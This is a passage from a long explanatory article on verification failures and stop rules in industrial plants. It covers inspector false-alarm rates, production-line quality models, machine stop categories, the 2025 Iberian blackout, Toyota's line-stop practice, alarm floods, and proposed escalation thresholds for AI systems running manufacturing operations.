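Shared parts other than sensors can also defeat a monitor. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* also calls for an analysis of shared power, processors, memory and communication. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the monitor or the fallback, the protection is lost. Sha and his colleagues planned to avoid this by putting the simple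 controller on its own chip.

### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when defects are rare. Suppose that one bottle in 1,000 is defective on the line that handles 36,000 an hour, and that the inspector flags 99 percent of the defective bottles and 1 percent of the good ones. In an average hour:

- 36 bottles are defective, and the inspector flags 35.6 of them.
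- 35,964 bottles are good, and the inspector flags 359.6 of them.

That makes about 395 flags an hour, of which only about 9 percent are real defects. If each flag halted the line, it would stop every nine seconds. Pushing the flagged bottles off the belt disrupts production much less, and about one defective bottle gets through every three hours.

Catching more defects would hardly change the proportion of flags that are correct. Even an inspector that caught every defective bottle would be right in only 9 percent of its flags, because good bottles so outnumber defective ones that wrongly flagging 1 percent of them produces most of the flags. Reducing that rate to 0.1 percent would make about half of the flags correct. At the 0.3 percent that Krones claims for its machine, a quarter would be correct.

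The plant can also require several flags in a row before it stops the line. With the original inspector, two in a row would occur by chance about four times an hour, three about once in 21 hours, and ten practically never. These rates hold only if the errors are independent, and they may not be, since a patch of foam can affect several neighbouring bottles.

A rule that counts only consecutive flags misses some persistent faults. If one of the washer's 20 pockets were broken, every twentieth bottle might come out dirty, and the inspector would never flag ten in a row. But flags per 1,000 bottles would rise from about 11 to about 60. A control chart with an upper 3-sigma limit of 21 flags would catch that in under two minutes.

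### When stopping pays

A needless rejection costs one bottle, but a needless stop can cost minutes of production. Kim and Gershwin (2005), in *Integrated quality and quantity modeling of a production line*, provide a way to weigh these stops against the defects that a faster check prevents. In their model, a machine is in one of three states: good, producing defects undetected, or down. It moves between them at four rates, which are per minute in this example:

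- *p* is the breakdown rate, for obvious failures such as a burnt-out motor.
- *g* is the rate of quality faults, at which a good machine begins to make defects.
- *r* is the repair rate.
- *f* is the rate at which a machine making defects stops, because someone detects the fault or because it breaks down anyway.

Each rate is one divided by an average time, so a repair rate of 0.1 per minute means repairs take ten minutes on average.

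Kim (2005), in *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line*, the thesis behind the model, derives the share of time in each state from a balance. Over a long period, the machine must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Let *G*, *B* and *D* be the shares of time in which the machine is good, making defects and down. It enters the defective state from the good one at a rate of *gG* and leaves it at *fB*. It leaves the good state at (*p* + *g*)*G* and returns only through repair, at *rD*. Therefore:

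*B* = (*g*/*f*) × *G*

*D* = ((*p* + *g*)/*r*) × *G*

The three shares add up to 1, which gives:

*G* = 1 / (1 + (*p* + *g*)/*r* + *g*/*f*)

Suppose that breakdowns and quality faults each occur once in 100 minutes of good running (*p* = *g* = 0.01) and that *r* = 0.1. If a machine making defects runs for 20 minutes before it stops, *f* is 0.05 and the good share is 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.71. A check that stops it after one minute raises *f* to 1 and the good share to 0.83.

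The faster check may also stop a machine that is working well. These false stops can be included in the formula by adding their rate to *p*, but only for a machine in the good state. The gain from the faster check disappears when that rate reaches 0.019 a minute, or about one false stop every 53 minutes of good running.

| Check | Good | Producing defects | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (*f* = 0.05) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
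| Fast (*f* = 1) | 82.6% | 0.8% | 16.5% |
| Fast, with a false stop every 53 minutes | 71.4% | 0.7% | 27.9% |

Even without false stops, the fast check increases the machine's downtime and slightly reduces the total number of parts, but it raises the output of good parts by about 16 percent. A manager who counted every part, including defective ones, would conclude that the check had hurt production.

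The break-even point assumes that a false stop takes as long as a repair. If an operator could recognise a false stop and restart in one minute, the plant could have a false stop about every five minutes before losing the gain. Making false stops shorter can therefore be as useful as making them rarer, provided the operator's quick judgement is right.

Kim also compared stopping at the first defect with waiting for two in a row, for two machines that each made one part per unit of time. Stopping at the first defect produced more good parts only if a machine in working order made at least about 99.7 percent of its parts correctly. Frequent quality faults and quick repairs also favoured stopping immediately. Kim concluded that, as long as inspection was reliable, stopping at the first defect was probably close to the best policy at Toyota's plants, where he put the yield above 99.99 percent.

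The 99.7 percent threshold doesn't work for faster lines. At that yield, a machine making one part a minute would produce a random defect about every five and a half hours, but the bottle line would produce nearly two a minute, which is too many to stop for each one.

### Where to put the check

The value of *f* depends partly on the distance between the machine and the check. If parts wait in a store between two machines before an inspector examines them, the store may be full of defective parts by the time the inspector sees the first one. Gershwin shows that when the first machine is faster than the second, the store is usually nearly full, so enlarging it can reduce the output of good parts. When the first machine is slower, the store stays almost empty, so enlarging it does little harm.

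More inspection doesn't always help. Gershwin simulated a line of 15 machines with every possible arrangement of inspection stations, 16,384 in all. The best arrangement of three stations produced more good parts than the worst arrangement of seven, and the best arrangement of eight did almost as well as putting a station after every machine.

### What the model leaves out

Gershwin calls the three-state machine model "much too simple". It assumes the same repair whether a motor has failed or a tool has worn out, although looking for a quality fault is expensive and often unnecessary after an ordinary breakdown. It also assumes that machines don't age and that inspection takes no time. Kim excluded learning from stops, which probably makes the model too pessimistic about jidoka, since finding a fault's cause is supposed to make the next fault less likely.

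The model's most serious omission is the cost of a defect that escapes. It counts a defective part as a lost good one, which may be fair if someone finds and scraps the part at the end of the line. If each defect instead reached a customer and cost the plant as much as a good part earns, the fast check would remain worthwhile until false stops came about every 19 minutes, rather than every 53 minutes as in the original calculation.

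Even with the fast check, the machine makes one defect for every 100 good parts, the ratio *g*/*f*. If an escaped defect costs more than 100 good parts earn, as a chip of glass in a capped bottle easily could, the machine loses money whenever it runs. The plant then needs a machine that goes wrong less often, an even faster check, or a way to hold the bottles back until someone has found the bad ones.

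## What should the system do when verification fails?

Holding bottles back until someone has checked them is one of the milder responses to a failed check. From mildest to strongest, the usual options are:

1. Hold the item that failed, and keep producing.
2. Quarantine everything made since the last good check.
3. Revert from the advanced controller to a conventional one.
4. Slow the machine down.
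5. Stop in a controlled way, using power to brake.
6. Cut the power.

A plant often needs two of these at once. When the bottling plant's inspection camera misses a test bottle, the plant should quarantine the bottles already made and stop the line before it makes more. Nobody knows when the camera failed, so the quarantine has to cover every bottle made since the camera last passed a test. With a test every half hour, that could be 18,000 bottles, even if the camera failed only a minute ago. Testing every five minutes would reduce that to 3,000. The quarantine works only if the plant knows which pallets the bottles are on and those pallets are still on site.

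Reverting to conventional control keeps production going, but like the tank's fallback controller, it doesn't help if both controllers rely on the same faulty sensor.

Slowing down gives people more time. At half speed, the bottle line makes half as many faulty decisions before an operator reacts, though caustic left in a bottle is just as harmful. Slowing a robot arm helps more, because its kinetic energy and its stopping distance under a constant braking force both rise with the square of its speed. Halving the speed cuts both to a quarter.

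The choice depends mainly on how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come. A hand in the filler justifies stopping the line at once, but a slightly underfilled bottle doesn't. If a fault develops slowly, the plant can try a mild response first and move to a stronger one if that fails. It also matters whether anyone can undo the damage. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan can't continue. If a gripper misses a cup, the robot can try again, unless it has knocked the cup onto the floor.

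When the cause is unclear, the stronger response makes sense, provided the plant can reverse it. Restarting a bottle line takes a few minutes. In other plants, the stop itself can injure someone or destroy the equipment.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the main standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

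A category 0 stop cuts this power immediately. It suits a small belt conveyor that friction halts almost at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. Cutting the power first would prolong the danger from a large circular saw, because the blade might coast for a minute, whereas the motor drive could brake it in five seconds.

A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on. A robot arm holding a windscreen over a car body might pause this way so that it keeps its exact position and can finish the job when the next part is ready.

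An emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from the German sensor maker Leuze. Both end with power to the motors cut off, so a software fault can't restart the motors. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the machine stays still only as long as its drive and controller work properly. A fault in either one may be why someone pressed the button.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* treats emergency stops as category 1. That is a reasonable default for heavy machinery, but category 0 is better where the machine stops quickly by itself, because it has fewer parts that can fail. Designers of category 1 stops can reduce the risk of failure with a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds, whether or not the braking has worked.

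Parts of the machine can still move under either category. Leuze distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends dangerous movement, from an emergency off, which cuts the energy supply. A vertical axis without a brake can drop under its own weight once that supply is cut.

### What counts as safe in different plants

In a mechanical press, the safe state is standstill. A flywheel stores energy, and a clutch connects the flywheel to the ram that shapes the metal. On many presses, compressed air holds the clutch closed and the brake open. When the control releases the air, or the air supply fails, springs disengage the clutch and apply the brake. The flywheel may keep spinning for minutes, so this stop protects a hand under the ram but doesn't make the press safe to repair.

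For a reactor with a heat-producing reaction, the safe state is feed closed and cooling on, usually with the stirrer running so that no part of the vessel overheats. Closing the feed valve keeps more chemicals from entering, but those already inside continue to react. Suppose the contents are at 80°C, the reaction runs out of control at 110°C, and the temperature would rise by 3 degrees a minute without cooling. A stop that also shut off the cooling would leave ten minutes before the reaction ran out of control, or fewer in practice, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If power fails, springs can close the feed valve and open the cooling valve, but the pump and stirrer need a backup supply.

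The furnace that makes the glass for the bottles can't safely stop for long. It holds molten glass at around 1,500°C and typically runs day and night for ten years or more. If it cools, the glass solidifies and the brick lining may crack. When a bottle-forming machine halts, the factory keeps the furnace hot and diverts the glass into a waste chute to remelt later. A blast furnace can go without its blast of hot air for some hours, but in a longer unplanned stop the iron and slag at the bottom may freeze. Before operators stop a furnace like this, they need to know how long it can safely stay stopped.

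### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto someone. Its emergency stop has to keep the motors running while a fallback controller brings the robot to a stable pose. This may not work if the robot is in the middle of a step or has its arms inside a machine.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict when it would work. Their robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. The fallback controller was supposed to bring the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground. The network estimated the following from the robot's current state *x*:

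V(*x*) = probability that a stop triggered in state *x* reaches the stance in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint passing its limit

A state counts as stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold. For the tank, one line of arithmetic showed when the fallback had to take over. Nobody can calculate the boundary of the stoppable states exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the network has to learn it from examples.

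The researchers produced the examples by loading states from ordinary runs of the task into a simulator and triggering the stop there. They labelled each state safe or unsafe according to what the simulated robot did. They began with three runs and added three more in each round, sampling most densely where the network had made large errors. After 17 rounds, they had 7,339 examples from 54 runs.

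| Test and sampling method | Training examples | Safe states classed correctly | Unsafe states classed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, targeted sampling | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot's recorded runs, targeted sampling | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |

Targeted sampling did much better than even sampling with the same number of examples, but slightly worse than even sampling with 71 percent more. The dangerous error, classing an unsafe state as safe, happened for about one unsafe state in eight in simulation and one in 17 on the recorded runs.

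The recorded runs are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the test included only five. Their states came from the real robot, but the stops that determined the labels were again simulated, so the figures measure how well the network predicts the simulator. A real floor may behave differently. In a separate simulation, the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent when the researchers widened the range of floor friction in both directions. They attribute the drop to high friction, because feet that can't slip a little may tip the robot over when it stops abruptly.

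A more cautious threshold catches more of the unsafe states. At the most cautious threshold Sun and colleagues report, the monitor recognised 99.4 percent of unsafe states but accepted only 62 percent of safe ones. They argue that accuracy above 99 percent satisfies SIL 2, one of the standard grades for the reliability of protective functions. That claim is too strong, because a grade for the whole stop would also have to cover failures of the sensors, the computer and the fallback controller.

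Even with a perfect monitor, it is unclear what the robot should do in a state where a stop would fail. Sun and colleagues propose triggering the stop before the robot enters such a state. But about 28 percent of the evenly sampled states were unsafe, mostly around picking up and putting down the object, so a robot that always stopped beforehand might never finish the task. In most of the unsafe cases, the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something during the stop. The researchers had trained the fallback controller without information about the surroundings, so a controller that drew the arms back along a clear path might help more than a better monitor. For future work, they suggest a recovery controller that first returns the robot to a state where it can stop safely.

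Standards for such robots are still being drafted. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, while the industrial robot standard doesn't address the risks of moving around. In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1, which is meant to fill this gap, as a committee draft under consultation. It covers robots in workplaces closed to the public, and a second part will cover how companies integrate them. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028.

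### How much of the plant to stop

A stop can cover one cell, a segment of several cells or the whole plant. Suppose a plant has 20 cells, and each has a false stop once every 40 hours. If every stop halts the whole plant, the plant stops every two hours. If it divides the cells into four segments of five, each segment stops every eight hours, and the other three can continue as long as they have parts to work on and somewhere to put them. Keeping a store of parts between segments, as Toyota does, makes this possible for a while.

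A stop that covers too little can be dangerous. If the filler halts but the conveyor feeding it keeps running, bottles pile up and break. Leuze explains that an emergency stop must cover the entire machine unless that would cause hazards, and that it may need to stop everything visible from the button. Someone who sees a colleague caught in a machine will press the nearest button without time to work out which equipment it controls. If a button covers only a limited area, the plant has to mark this. The stop also must not impair the safety functions of neighbouring machines, for example by cutting off the compressed air that holds a clamp shut.

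Separate stops can interact even when each works as designed. If five pumps share a load and one trips, the other four each carry 25 percent more. If that overloads a second pump and it trips too, the remaining three each carry 67 percent more than at the start and will probably trip as well. The best-documented recent example of such a cascade comes from the electricity grid, though it spread through rising voltage instead of overload.

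### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage gets high enough that it could damage the equipment. But many of the plants in Spain were helping to keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. This is power that flows back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work, and too much of it raises the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at neighbouring plants and brought their relays closer to tripping.

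| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco are disconnected |

The voltage on the main grid was within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts when this sequence began. Albustami and Taha (2025) report in *The Iberian Blackout* that it was 417.9 kilovolts just before the Granada trip. They explain that the relays generally measure the voltage inside a plant or its local network, which can differ from the voltage that grid operators monitor. The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, and they stopped absorbing any when they tripped.

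Whether one trip causes another depends on how far the voltage rises and how much margin the next relay has. In a simplified case, three plants disconnect at 435, 436 and 437 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 435, the first plant trips and pushes it to 437, which trips the other two. If each disconnection added only half a kilovolt, the voltage would stop at 435.5 and two plants would stay connected.

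Spain's rules left little margin between the voltage the grid could reach and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the rules allowed the grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants had set their relays below the required level, and some relays tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Correct settings would have prevented some of the trips, but because the margin was so narrow, even a correctly set relay could have added to the cascade.

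Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had disconnected some of the rest when the voltage was low during earlier grid swings, and they had to reconnect it by hand. Albustami and Taha, citing the investigation, write that staff had 38 seconds to do this, which was not enough.

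The automatic defence plans then disconnected customers, a response meant for falling frequency caused by a shortage of generation. The plans worked as designed, but ENTSO-E found that they couldn't stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting customers can make overvoltage worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage.

The relays contributed to the cascade, but the investigators found no single root cause and put much of the blame on weak voltage control. Their simulations suggest that more reserve equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Raising the relay settings would also help, but it exposes each plant's equipment to higher voltage for the benefit of everyone else on the grid. Owners therefore have little reason to do it unless a rule requires it.

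The investigators recommended switching the shunt reactors automatically and checking that relay settings suit the grid as well as the plant. They also recommended that grid operators investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, notes that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain.

Albustami and Taha propose calculating in advance which relays would trip after a given event, and whether a fast change in reactive power could prevent those trips. In simulations that included a model grid with 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that led to a further trip within the time the relays take to act. The method would still need good data from real plants, including relay settings that grid operators may not have.

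## How is an escalation rule written?

An escalation rule specifies whom to tell about a failed verification, how long that person has to respond, and what happens if they don't. Toyota has such a rule for its assembly lines. A team leader often has less time to deal with a problem than the 38 seconds that Spain's grid staff had, but the line stops if the leader doesn't resolve it in time.

### Toyota's fixed-position stop

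Toyota calls its rule the fixed-position stop. A worker who notices something wrong pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard to show the supervisor which station needs help. The line keeps moving to the next fixed position, where one complete job ends. This description comes from a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*.

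Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*, drawing on a handbook by Liker and Meier, puts the delay between a worker pulling the cord and the line stopping at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. The leader's arrival alone doesn't cancel the stop, but if the leader and the worker correct the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Most problems end this way.

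An immediate stop would interrupt other workers halfway through a task, and someone might forget to finish tightening a bolt. Every stop also takes up time afterwards, because workers restart one by one and have to get back in step. Delaying the stop is acceptable because only one car passes a station in each work cycle, but on the bottle line, 300 bottles would pass in 30 seconds.

In the Toyota layout Liker and Meier describe, a worker can stop one segment of the line without immediately stopping the rest. People often say that any Toyota worker can stop the entire factory, and Toyota sometimes says something similar, but this is shorthand. The line consists of straight segments joined by turns, with a small store of work at each turn. When one segment stops, the next can keep working from the store. The stores hold no more than about ten minutes of work in total, so a long stop still spreads.

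### The parts of a rule

A rule for the bottle line can have the same parts. Here the trigger is the control chart limit of 21 flags per 1,000 bottles, which would catch a broken pocket in the washer.

| Part | Example for the bottle line |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The inspector flags more than 21 of the last 1,000 bottles |
| First responder | The line operator |
| Information shown | Pictures of the flagged bottles and the washer pocket each came from |
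| Deadline | Three minutes |
| Default if nobody acts | The line stops |
| Next tier | The shift supervisor when the line stops, and a maintenance engineer 15 minutes later |
| Restart | The supervisor, after a repair and a trial run of 200 clean bottles with the filler off |
| Record | The time, trigger, response and cause, and whether the flags were correct |

The plant should set the deadline according to how much exposure it can accept. With one of its 20 pockets broken, the washer turns out 30 dirty bottles a minute. The inspector rejects 99 percent of them, so waiting three minutes for the operator lets through about one dirty bottle. If the inspector itself has failed a test, the plant no longer has that protection, and the line should stop before calling the operator.

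The operator also needs to know what to do. One principle in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* is that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A message that reports an unusual flag rate without specifying an action would not meet this principle.

### Stop on silence or continue?

Toyota's line stops if nobody responds to an alert, but Knight Capital's router kept running when 97 e-mails went unread, although nobody seems to have chosen that default. Lean Blog describes a similar weakness at a hospital, whose "stop the line" system for patient safety sent calls to an e-mail inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

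An operator who doesn't respond to an alert may be away, may be dealing with another alarm or may never have received the message. The operator may also have looked and found nothing wrong, which is the only one of these reasons that justifies continuing. The rule should therefore require the operator to confirm that finding with a separate action, such as pressing a "continue" button and giving a reason. Silencing the buzzer shouldn't count as confirmation.

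A rough calculation helps with the choice of default. Let *p* be the chance that the signal is genuine, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and *S* the cost of stopping. Stopping on silence is the better default when:

*p* × *H* > *S*

The bottle line loses 3,000 bottles in a five-minute stop. If only 9 percent of signals are genuine, as with the single flags in the earlier example, stopping is justified only if it prevents harm equivalent to more than 33,000 bottles when the fault is real. After ten flags in a row, the chance of a real fault might be 90 percent, and the threshold falls to about 3,300. A plant with a poor trigger has a good reason to let the line keep running when nobody responds, but it would do better to improve the trigger.

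Stopping when nobody responds is right if the fault could injure someone or cause irreversible damage, provided the plant can stop safely. It is also fail-safe, because a lost message leads to a stop. Production should continue if stopping would do more harm than the fault. One odd temperature reading from a glass furnace, for example, shouldn't shut off the heat just because the operator is in another room. The rule then needs a second person to call within minutes, or the fault could continue all night.

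Many plants can choose something in between. If inspectors can still find the fault in a finished bottle, the bottle line could hold all its finished pallets after three minutes without a response and stop after ten.

A rule that stops production when nobody answers a call works only if someone is usually free to answer. If calls arrive at random, a team leader who spends 40 percent of the shift on them will already be busy when about 40 percent of new ones arrive. Liker and Meier advise against introducing a stop cord before the process is stable and enough leaders are in place, because the calls would overwhelm the people meant to help.

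### Who may restart

At Toyota, no restart is needed if a leader cancels the stop in time. If a segment does stop, workers hear a signal when it is about to move again.

After a stop on the bottle line, the operator could reasonably restart if the cause is known and gone, such as foam that someone has wiped off a lens. If nobody knows the cause, the supervisor or an engineer should decide. The decision should also go up a tier when the line has stopped three times in a shift for the same supposed reason, because the explanation is probably wrong. Where people could be hurt, a rule can leave the restart to one named person, as the US offshore rules do. Ideally, whoever decides isn't judged mainly on output.

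The plant also needs evidence that the repair worked. After the inspector misses a test bottle, the plant might require it to reject several in a row. One success means little, since an inspector that catches half of all defective bottles would pass half the time. It would pass five tests in a row only 3 percent of the time. An inspector that catches 90 percent would pass all five 59 percent of the time, and ruling that out with 95 percent confidence takes 29 test bottles. (This assumes that the results are independent and that the test bottles are as hard to judge as real defects.)

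### The out-of-control action plan

Toyota's rule brings a skilled person to the problem and relies on their judgement. Semiconductor plants often write down more of the diagnostic steps in advance, in an out-of-control action plan. The plan lists the checks an operator should make when a control chart signals a fault, and what to do after each result.

Suppose a machine coats wafers, the thin discs that a plant cuts into chips, with a film that should be 100 nanometres thick. The chart's lines are at 97 and 103 nanometres, and the latest reading is 104. The operator might follow these steps:

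1. Hold the batch and repeat the measurement once. If the second reading is normal, record a measurement error and continue.
2. If it is still high, measure a reference wafer of known thickness. If that reading is wrong too, take the gauge out of use and call a technician.
3. If the gauge is right, stop the coating machine and compare its temperature, gas flow and program with the correct settings. Correct any difference, then coat a test wafer.
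4. If the test wafer is normal, restart the machine and check every batch since the last good reading.
5. If the settings were already correct, or the test wafer is also wrong, call the process engineer, who alone may restart the machine.

The first two steps separate errors that affect one reading from faults that affect all of them. NIST's *Remedial actions*, guidance on measurement from the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction. After a chance result or a recording error, the operator only has to discard the measurement, but wear or dirt on a reference object can shift every later reading. The example allows only one repeat because an operator who keeps measuring a borderline wafer will eventually get a normal result.

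*A framework for implementation of statistical process control* (Does, Schippers and Trip, 1997) describes a ten-step method used at Philips Semiconductors and other companies. Writing the action plan is step eight, after a team has studied the causes of faults, chosen its measurements and set up control charts. This step typically takes about three of the method's 39 weeks. The team includes operators, and the method requires managers to delegate authority to the lowest possible level. Without that authority, an operator could follow the first two steps above but would have to find a manager before the third.

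Action plans can become too long. *A Novel Out-of-Control Action Plan (OCAP) for Optimizing Efficiency and Quality* (2024) deals with wafer probing, the electrical testing of chips before the plant cuts them apart. It criticises traditional plans for redundant and complicated steps that delay production.

Escalations can also start too often. SymphonyAI's sales document *Automated out-of-control action plans drives 400% in reduction of unplanned downtime* describes an electronics manufacturer with 400 tools, where each alert halted production until an operator and an engineer had dealt with it. Downtime can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the title's figure is wrong, but the problem is plausible. If each tool had a single chart with one new point an hour, 3-sigma control limits would produce about one false alert an hour across the plant.

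### How many reviewers?

The inspector with a 1 percent false-flag rate flags about 395 bottles an hour. If a person looks at each one for 30 seconds, the work comes to:

395 × 30 seconds = 11,850 seconds, or 3.3 hours of work every hour

Four reviewers could just keep up, but they would be busy 82 percent of the time, so a plant that limits busy time to 80 percent needs five. Reviewers need spare time because flags arrive unevenly. If flags arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 27 seconds with four reviewers and 6 seconds with five.

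If the reviewers also decide whether to stop the line, the wait for a reviewer adds to exposure. With five reviewers, the wait and review together average 36 seconds, during which 360 bottles pass. With four, they average 57 seconds, and 570 bottles pass.

There are cheaper solutions than hiring five people:

| Change | Flags to review per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 395 | 5 |
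| Wrongly flag 0.3% of good bottles instead of 1% | 144 | 2 |
| Review one flagged bottle in five | 79 | 1 |
| Run the line at half speed | 198 | 3 |

Reducing false flags is best if the plant can do it without missing more defects. Reviewing a sample works when the machine has already removed every flagged bottle from the belt and the review only checks the machine's accuracy. The plant then loses the good bottles that nobody looks at, nearly 290 an hour. Running at half speed halves output and saves two reviewers, so it makes sense mainly as a temporary measure when someone is absent.

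Another solution is to group flags that share a cause. The 30 dirty bottles a minute from a broken washer pocket could appear on the reviewer's screen as one case. Slaugenhaupt's *From managing to optimizing alarms* gives the example of an air compressor that supplies many valves. When it fails, the operator needs the compressor's alarm but not a dozen more from equipment that has lost its air. The system can suppress those automatically, but somebody has to write the rules, and they could hide the alarm from a valve that failed for a different reason.

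### Alarm floods and Milford Haven

Control rooms have the same capacity problem, and it is usually worst when something goes wrong in the plant, because one fault can set off many alarms.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept running a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that one vessel's outlet valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it filled and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system wasn't designed for so much liquid, and an outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and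 the fires burned for two days.

According to HSE, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the preceding five hours. At one alarm every ten minutes, the usual target for normal running, they would have had 30 in that time. HSE found that staff responded less effectively because there were too many alarms, and that the control screens gave no proper overview of the process. It also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A rule requiring a shutdown once staff could no longer keep up with the alarms might have settled sooner whether to keep the unit running. It would not have corrected the false valve reading or the poor maintenance that HSE also blamed.

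The best-known limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA's guide Publication 191 and the US standard ISA-18.2. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports them as follows.

| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | EEMUA 191 (1999) | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| After an upset | Under 10 is manageable, over 20 is hard to cope with | Under 10 |

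The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives much the same targets. It defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A system should be in flood less than 1 percent of the time, or about seven hours a month. EEMUA published the fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

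The limits depend on how long an alarm takes to deal with. That includes the time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, act, and confirm that the process has recovered, according to a passage from ISA-18.2 in exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi-Operator Control Room*. The IChemE Safety Centre puts the average at ten minutes.

Operators in a simulator were much faster. Chemical Processing describes tests in which refinery operators and pipeline controllers answered alarms for an hour. They took 19 seconds per alarm when 15 alarms arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the higher rate they had only 20 seconds per alarm, so a queue formed. An operator who takes 26 seconds per alarm answers about 23 in ten minutes and leaves seven waiting.

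The researchers concluded that the published limits are conservative. That may be true for short bursts, but the participants had no other work, while control room operators also make routine adjustments and talk to staff in the plant. Real peaks can also exceed the highest rate tested. In an HSE study that Chemical Processing cites, 95 percent of control consoles had average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes.

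### Thresholds for AI-run operations

Some manufacturers now use AI systems that order parts, schedule maintenance and rearrange production. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) proposes sorting these systems' decisions into three zones. The system proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation when the risk or novelty is moderate, and waits for a full review when either is high. Panigrahi doesn't specify what happens if nobody confirms during the pause.

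Panigrahi wants the managers who run the process to set the thresholds, because suppliers and IT departments don't know what a false escalation or a missed fault costs on a particular line. This is sensible for production decisions, but for safety limits it would give the choice to people who also have output targets to meet.

Panigrahi also suggests tracking how often the system escalates, how long people take to respond, and whether the cases it marks as uncertain are the ones that need correction. The last measure is the most useful. Panigrahi treats an escalation rate that stays flat as volume grows as a sign that the system isn't learning, but a flat rate could just mean that the share of difficult cases hasn't changed.

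*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a measurement crosses a hard threshold, the system should automatically narrow the range of actions the AI may take. If the problem persists, the system reverts to a more conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise each commitment. Toyota calls a person first and stops the line if that fails. Starting with automatic restrictions suits faster systems better, because the restrictions take effect while the person is still finding out what is wrong.

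They also count repeated small corrections as a warning. In the tank example, the monitor might block one excessive inflow without needing to call the operator, but a hundred blocked commands in an hour would suggest that the learned controller no longer fits the tank's behavior. Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by weighing missed faults, false alarms and delay against the reviewers' workload, and logging the state, trigger, action and reason each time.

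Neither proposal comes with evidence from a test. Dai and colleagues call their article conceptual, and Panigrahi, the chief operating officer of a software company that sells to manufacturers, reports no results from a plant. A manufacturer could start by applying a proposed threshold to its past decisions and counting how many would have gone to a person and how many known faults would have passed. The count would leave out faults that nobody found.

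## What do laws and standards require of a stop?

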